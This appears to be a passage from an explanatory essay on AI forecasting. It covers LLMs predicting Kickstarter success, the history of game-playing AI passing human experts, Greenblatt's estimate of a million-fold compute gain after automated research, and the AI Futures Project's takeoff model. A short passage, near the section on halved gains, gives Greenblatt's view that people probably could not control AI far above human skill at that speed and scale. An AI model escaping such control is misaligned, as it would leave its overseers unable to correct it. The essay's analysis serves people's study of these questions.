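The managers also did much better on a measure that matters more to investors, how much money their top picks raised. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and a few of them raised most of the money. The managers' top five raised 85% as much as the actual top five, level with many of the stronger models and far ahead of the best investor, at 50%. The managers were good at spotting the big successes even though they ordered the mediocre projects badly.

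### Why adding a person made the ranking worse

When the researchers averaged the rankings of Gemini and the best investor, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. A simple formula shows why. If two forecasters' rankings have correlations a and b with the outcome and r with each other, the correlation of their average with the outcome is approximately

(a + b) / √(2 + 2r).

With a = 0.74 and b = 0.45, this gives 0.67 if r is about 0.58, the top of the range *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* reports between the investors and the best models. The average would have beaten Gemini alone only if r had been below about 0.29. At 0.58, even the best weighted average would have put almost no weight on the investor's ranking, because Gemini's already contained nearly everything useful in it.

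An investor who knew something that wasn't in the summary could have a lower r and improve the combined result. So could an investor who discussed the projects with the model instead of having a formula combine their answers. The finding is therefore a reason not to routinely average in a weaker judge's answers, but it doesn't show that people have nothing to add.

### From ranking ventures to running one

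Choosing between finished proposals is a small part of running a company. Suppose a business picks the better of two products 79% of the time instead of 67%, but the better product succeeds only 30% of the time and the other always fails. The business's success rate then rises only from about 20% to 24%. A system that was also better at developing and selling the product would raise it much more, but the Kickstarter contest didn't test those skills.

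The contest also did not involve rivals who responded to the forecasts, and its results arrived within weeks. It therefore weakens the broader idea that business judgment is beyond AI, but does not test Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range strategy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* cites research by Allen and McDonald (2026) in which language models outperformed people in simplified strategy simulations. The simulations had well-defined payoffs, which real companies often lack.

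A fuller test would give an AI a budget and let it set prices, hire, negotiate and deal with the results of its decisions. Suppliers and customers would have time to look for weaknesses, as attackers did with Go programs. The test would also need many companies to be informative. If 20% of companies run by people succeeded and 30% of those run by AI did, researchers would need about 150 of each for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

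## How far above the best humans AI might go

AI could overtake the best people at a task and then stay only slightly ahead of them, or it could keep improving until it is far ahead. Games provide the longest records of what happens after a program passes the best humans. No such record exists for scientific research or most other work, so estimates there depend on extrapolation.

### How long programs took to pass the best players

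Chess programs took about half a century to get from beginner to best in the world. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts from 1957, when a program probably played at an Elo rating of about 800, to 2006, when Rybka reached 2902, higher than any person's rating. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov nine years earlier, but one match doesn't prove that it was the better player overall. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that Go took more than 30 years. AI Impacts also has figures for the video game StarCraft and for ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs.

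| Task | Stretch of ability | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to best human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to best human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The early dates are uncertain. The 1957 chess rating comes from a graph without sources, and early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments, so experts had to guess their strength. The figures also measure years of human research, not training time. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play in days, but only after researchers had spent decades learning how to build such a program.

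This history counts against the idea that, because all human brains are so similar, AI will go quickly from ordinary to exceptional ability. Scott Alexander once found that idea convincing, but in *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* he calls Grace's evidence against it "overall very convincing".

### What happened above the best players

Chess programs kept improving at least as fast after they passed the best humans. Between 1957 and 2006, the top program's rating rose by about 2,100 points, or 43 a year. By July 2020 it had risen another 656 points, or 47 a year, to 3558.

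Progress required enormous increases in computing power. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, reports that chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled in power, or about 100 to 200 points for a tenfold increase. To produce the 656-point gain alone, the hardware would have had to become between 2,000 and 4 million times as powerful. Better algorithms presumably account for much of the gain.

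Grace gives several reasons why games may be a poor guide to general ability. Chess, Go, poker and backgammon are similar kinds of problem, so they could all be exceptions. Progress in games may also have depended mostly on hardware, while progress in general AI may come more from better algorithms or more training data.

Human thinking may also improve faster with scale than chess programs do. Grace makes a rough estimate using standard deviations (SDs). About two-thirds of people are within one SD of the average.

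1. The SD of human brain size is about 10% of the average, so doubling a brain's size is an increase of about 7 SDs.
2. Brain size has a correlation of about one-third with intelligence, which suggests a gain of about 2 SDs in intelligence.
3. If half of that gain carries over to chess, the player improves by 1 SD, or about 300 Elo points.

That is five to ten times what chess programs gained from a doubling of hardware. Grace concedes that every step is doubtful. A correlation between people doesn't show what enlarging a brain would do, and nobody has observed a brain twice the normal size. But if AI systems come to work more like brains than like chess programs, they could cross the human range faster and go further beyond it.

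Grace also gives a reason to expect the opposite. A general system needs many skills, and each may cross the human range at a different time. Its overall performance would then rise gradually even if some skills improved suddenly.

### A million-fold gain in one year

Ryan Greenblatt extrapolates much further in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which he describes as more speculative than his usual work. He considers the first year after AI becomes able to do nearly all the research at an AI company without human help, assuming the company moves as fast as possible.

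He measures progress in effective compute, which counts a software improvement as the increase in computing power that would have had the same effect. If a company's new training method does with 1,000 chips what the old one would have needed 10,000 to do, its effective compute has grown tenfold, even though it hasn't bought any more chips.

Greenblatt's median estimate is that effective compute would grow tenfold six times in that year, or a million-fold in total. That is about as much as five years of progress at the recent rate. A company could use the gains to run more copies of its AI, run them faster or make them more skilled. He guesses that each tenfold gain could provide all of these together:

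- 3 times as many copies;
- 1.25 times the speed;
- a 20-fold better rank among human professionals, such as going from the 2,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best.

Nobody can rank higher than first, so Greenblatt extends the scale by imagining more Earths. An AI ten times better in rank than the best human would match the best person among the combined populations of ten Earths.

He thinks this scale understates progress far above human level, because today's best Go program could probably beat the best player from a billion Earths. So he prefers to measure skill in standard deviations (SDs) within a profession, and estimates that each tenfold gain adds about 1.2 SDs. The AI starts 0.5 to 1 SD below the best human, gains 7.2 SDs and finishes about 6 SDs above the best human.

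| | When AI takes over the research | After six tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed relative to a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of human workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Skill relative to the best human | 0.5 to 1 SD below | About 6 SDs above |

In a profession with 2 million members, someone 1 SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone 3 SDs above ranks about 2,700th, and the best person is nearly 5 SDs above. The AI would be 6 SDs above that person, which is a larger gap than the one between that person and the median. That would put the AI about 11 SDs above the median. Greenblatt suspects that human variation ends somewhere between 7 and 9 SDs above it.

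An AI's lead over humans can look much larger when measured by rank than in standard deviations. If each tenfold gain improves an AI's rank 20-fold, one that started as the tenth-best researcher would become as good as the best researcher from about 6 million Earths. In a profession of 2 million people, that is only about 2.5 standard deviations above the best human.

### Where the 50 and the 1.2 come from

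The speed of 50 times a person's combines four guesses:

| Source of speed | Factor |
|---|---|
| Working at all hours without getting tired | 3 |
| Thinking faster | 5 |
| Coordinating better | 2 |
| Spending less computing power on easy steps, or handing them to a faster model | 2 |

These factors multiply to 60, which Greenblatt rounds down partly because he worries he is overestimating. Only the factor of five comes from faster thinking in the ordinary sense. Without the last two factors, the AI would be 15 times as fast as a person at the start and about 57 times as fast a year later. Amdahl's law also applies, so a project that spends much of its time waiting for experiments would speed up by far less.

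The figure of 1.2 SDs comes mainly from exams. Greenblatt compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by converting their percentiles among human test-takers into SDs. For example, going from the 84th percentile to the 98th is a gain of about 1 SD.

| Exam | GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| SAT (college admission) | 0.5 SDs |
| GRE quantitative (graduate admission) | 1.0 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
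| GRE verbal | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus | 1.9 |

The average improvement is 1.2 SDs. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, or 1 to 1.5 tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase was worth about 0.8 to 1.2 SDs. OpenAI's later reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, also improved by about 1 SD at each step in competitive programming and mathematics. Greenblatt thinks each had roughly ten times as much effective compute for reinforcement learning as the one before.

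Other comparisons suggest larger gains. Greenblatt estimates about 2 to 6 SDs per tenfold gain when based on human brain size, and 2 to 4 when based on AlphaGo Zero's progress during training. He gives these comparisons less weight, partly because progress within one training run can look misleadingly fast. Overall, he puts the figure at a bit above 1 SD, "with huge error bars".

Greenblatt also expects better software to make AI more skilled, cheaper and faster at the same time. That is possible, but the exam results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 aren't evidence for it. GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-3.5 when OpenAI released it, so the same money would have bought fewer copies.

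### If each gain is worth half as much

A value of 0.6 SDs is quite plausible. In the chess figures, each tenfold increase in hardware added 100 to 200 Elo points. Grace puts one SD among chess players at about 300 points, so each tenfold increase added only 0.3 to 0.7 SDs. The comparison is loose because the chess programs used extra hardware to search more moves during a game, whereas effective compute mostly concerns training.

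The table shows how far above the best human an AI would finish, using Greenblatt's starting point.

| SDs per tenfold gain | After three tenfold gains | After six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | About 1 SD above | About 3 |
| 1.2 | About 3 | About 6 |
| 3 | About 8 | About 17 |

If each tenfold gain adds 0.6 SDs, six of them would bring the AI to about 8 SDs above the median of a profession with 2 million members. That is within the range where Greenblatt suspects human variation ends, so the AI might only be comparable to the most talented person who could ever exist. There would still be 20 million copies working at 200 times human speed, because halving the gain in skill doesn't affect the number of copies or their speed.

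The difference could determine whether people can control such systems. Greenblatt thinks people probably couldn't control AI 6 SDs above the human range at that speed and scale. He thinks they might barely manage it at 4 SDs, but only with strict limits on speed and numbers and a great deal of human checking.

### Do differences between people show what lies beyond them?

SDs measure how rare an ability is, not how much it improves results. Someone betting on the biased coin with far better judgment than anyone alive would still be right only 60% of the time. In chess, the 656-point lead is only about 2.2 SDs, but it is enough to win almost every game against the best human.

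Greenblatt argues that in AI research, greater skill still helps at the top of the human range, since the best researcher at an AI company accomplishes much more than the median one. He infers that the benefits probably don't stop right at the best human. But 6 standard deviations is more than the distance from the median to the best, and he accepts that the benefits might level off soon after the best human, even if human performance shows no sign of this.

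Suppose the best researcher at a company learns four times as much from each experiment as the median one, and the gap between them is 3 standard deviations (SDs). If every further 3 SDs also multiplied the amount learned by four, an AI 6 SDs above the best researcher would learn 16 times as much as that researcher. If the first 3 SDs above the best researcher only doubled the amount learned and the next 3 added 40%, the AI would learn 2.8 times as much. Both possibilities fit the same data on people.

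A single number on the human scale may also describe AI poorly, because AI's strengths are distributed differently from people's. A system that matches top researchers overall could already be far better than them at some parts of the job, such as writing code, and worse at others.

Greenblatt also suggests a method that relies less on old exam results. Once AI can do all of a company's research, the company could check how long AI took to go from the level of its median researcher to that of its best few, a gap of about 3 SDs. If this took two years at the ordinary rate of progress, five more years' worth of progress would add about 7.5 SDs. If it took three years, the gain would be about 5 SDs. This method still assumes that progress above the best humans resembles progress just below them.

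### Would the gains keep coming?

Even if each tenfold gain is worth 1.2 SDs, AI may not achieve six of them in a year. Better AI can do more research, but discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Eth and Davidson concluded that AI software was probably improving faster than the number of human researchers was growing. In their model, this means progress would accelerate once AI did the research, even without more hardware.

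In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden expect a significant acceleration around the time AI passes top humans in science and engineering, though a less extreme one than some forecasters expect. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes a July 2026 report arguing that even millions of automated researchers might not produce runaway progress soon, because some research can't be done in parallel.

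The AI Futures Project models this in more detail. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland of the project explains why its model emphasizes research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. An AI company with unlimited programmers would still have to wait for computing power to run its experiments. As he recalls, such a company gets only about a 15-fold speed-up in the model. Better taste helps more because it gets more out of each experiment. If the same limit applied to Greenblatt's 20 million copies, their judgment would matter much more than their numbers.

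The model includes four milestones from top-human ability upward, which AI Futures Project defines as follows:

- A superhuman AI researcher has taste equal to that of the best human researcher and can do all AI research. Despite its name, it only has to match the best person's taste.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher.
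- A top-human-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The project measures these gaps in standard deviations (SDs). If the best human is 5 SDs above the median, a superintelligence has to be 10 SDs above the best human. Greenblatt's AI, at 6 SDs, would fall well short of that.

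Whether taste alone can make progress accelerate depends on two numbers. Let β be how many tenfold increases in accumulated research it takes to make software ten times as efficient. Let m be how many tenfold increases in research effort the company then gets from the AI's better taste. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes

2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if m is greater than β. In the median case of the December 2025 version, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248, so each doubling took about 20% longer than the last. If the first took a month, ten would take about 26 months. In the project's earlier AI 2027 model, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the last, so ten would take just over three months.

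The project estimates m partly from surveys about how much better the best researchers are than the median. It also uses how fast AI has crossed the human range in other fields, so some of the doubts about that history apply to its forecast too. In 38% of the December simulations, progress from taste alone accelerated. Extra hardware and better coding, which the formula leaves out, would make progress faster in every case.

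This replaces a much cruder estimate in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*. It gave a middle estimate of 19 years for people alone to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. At 25 times human speed, that range becomes about one month to 15 years.

The latest version, from 2026, changes the forecast in both directions. AI Futures Project now includes the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast progress less likely. But Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, and raised his estimate of the best researchers' advantage over the median from 3.7-fold to fourfold.

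He made those changes because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, one of the first attempts to measure research taste in AI. In preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose answers the evaluators could check. Such tasks may not test the judgment that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment lacked.
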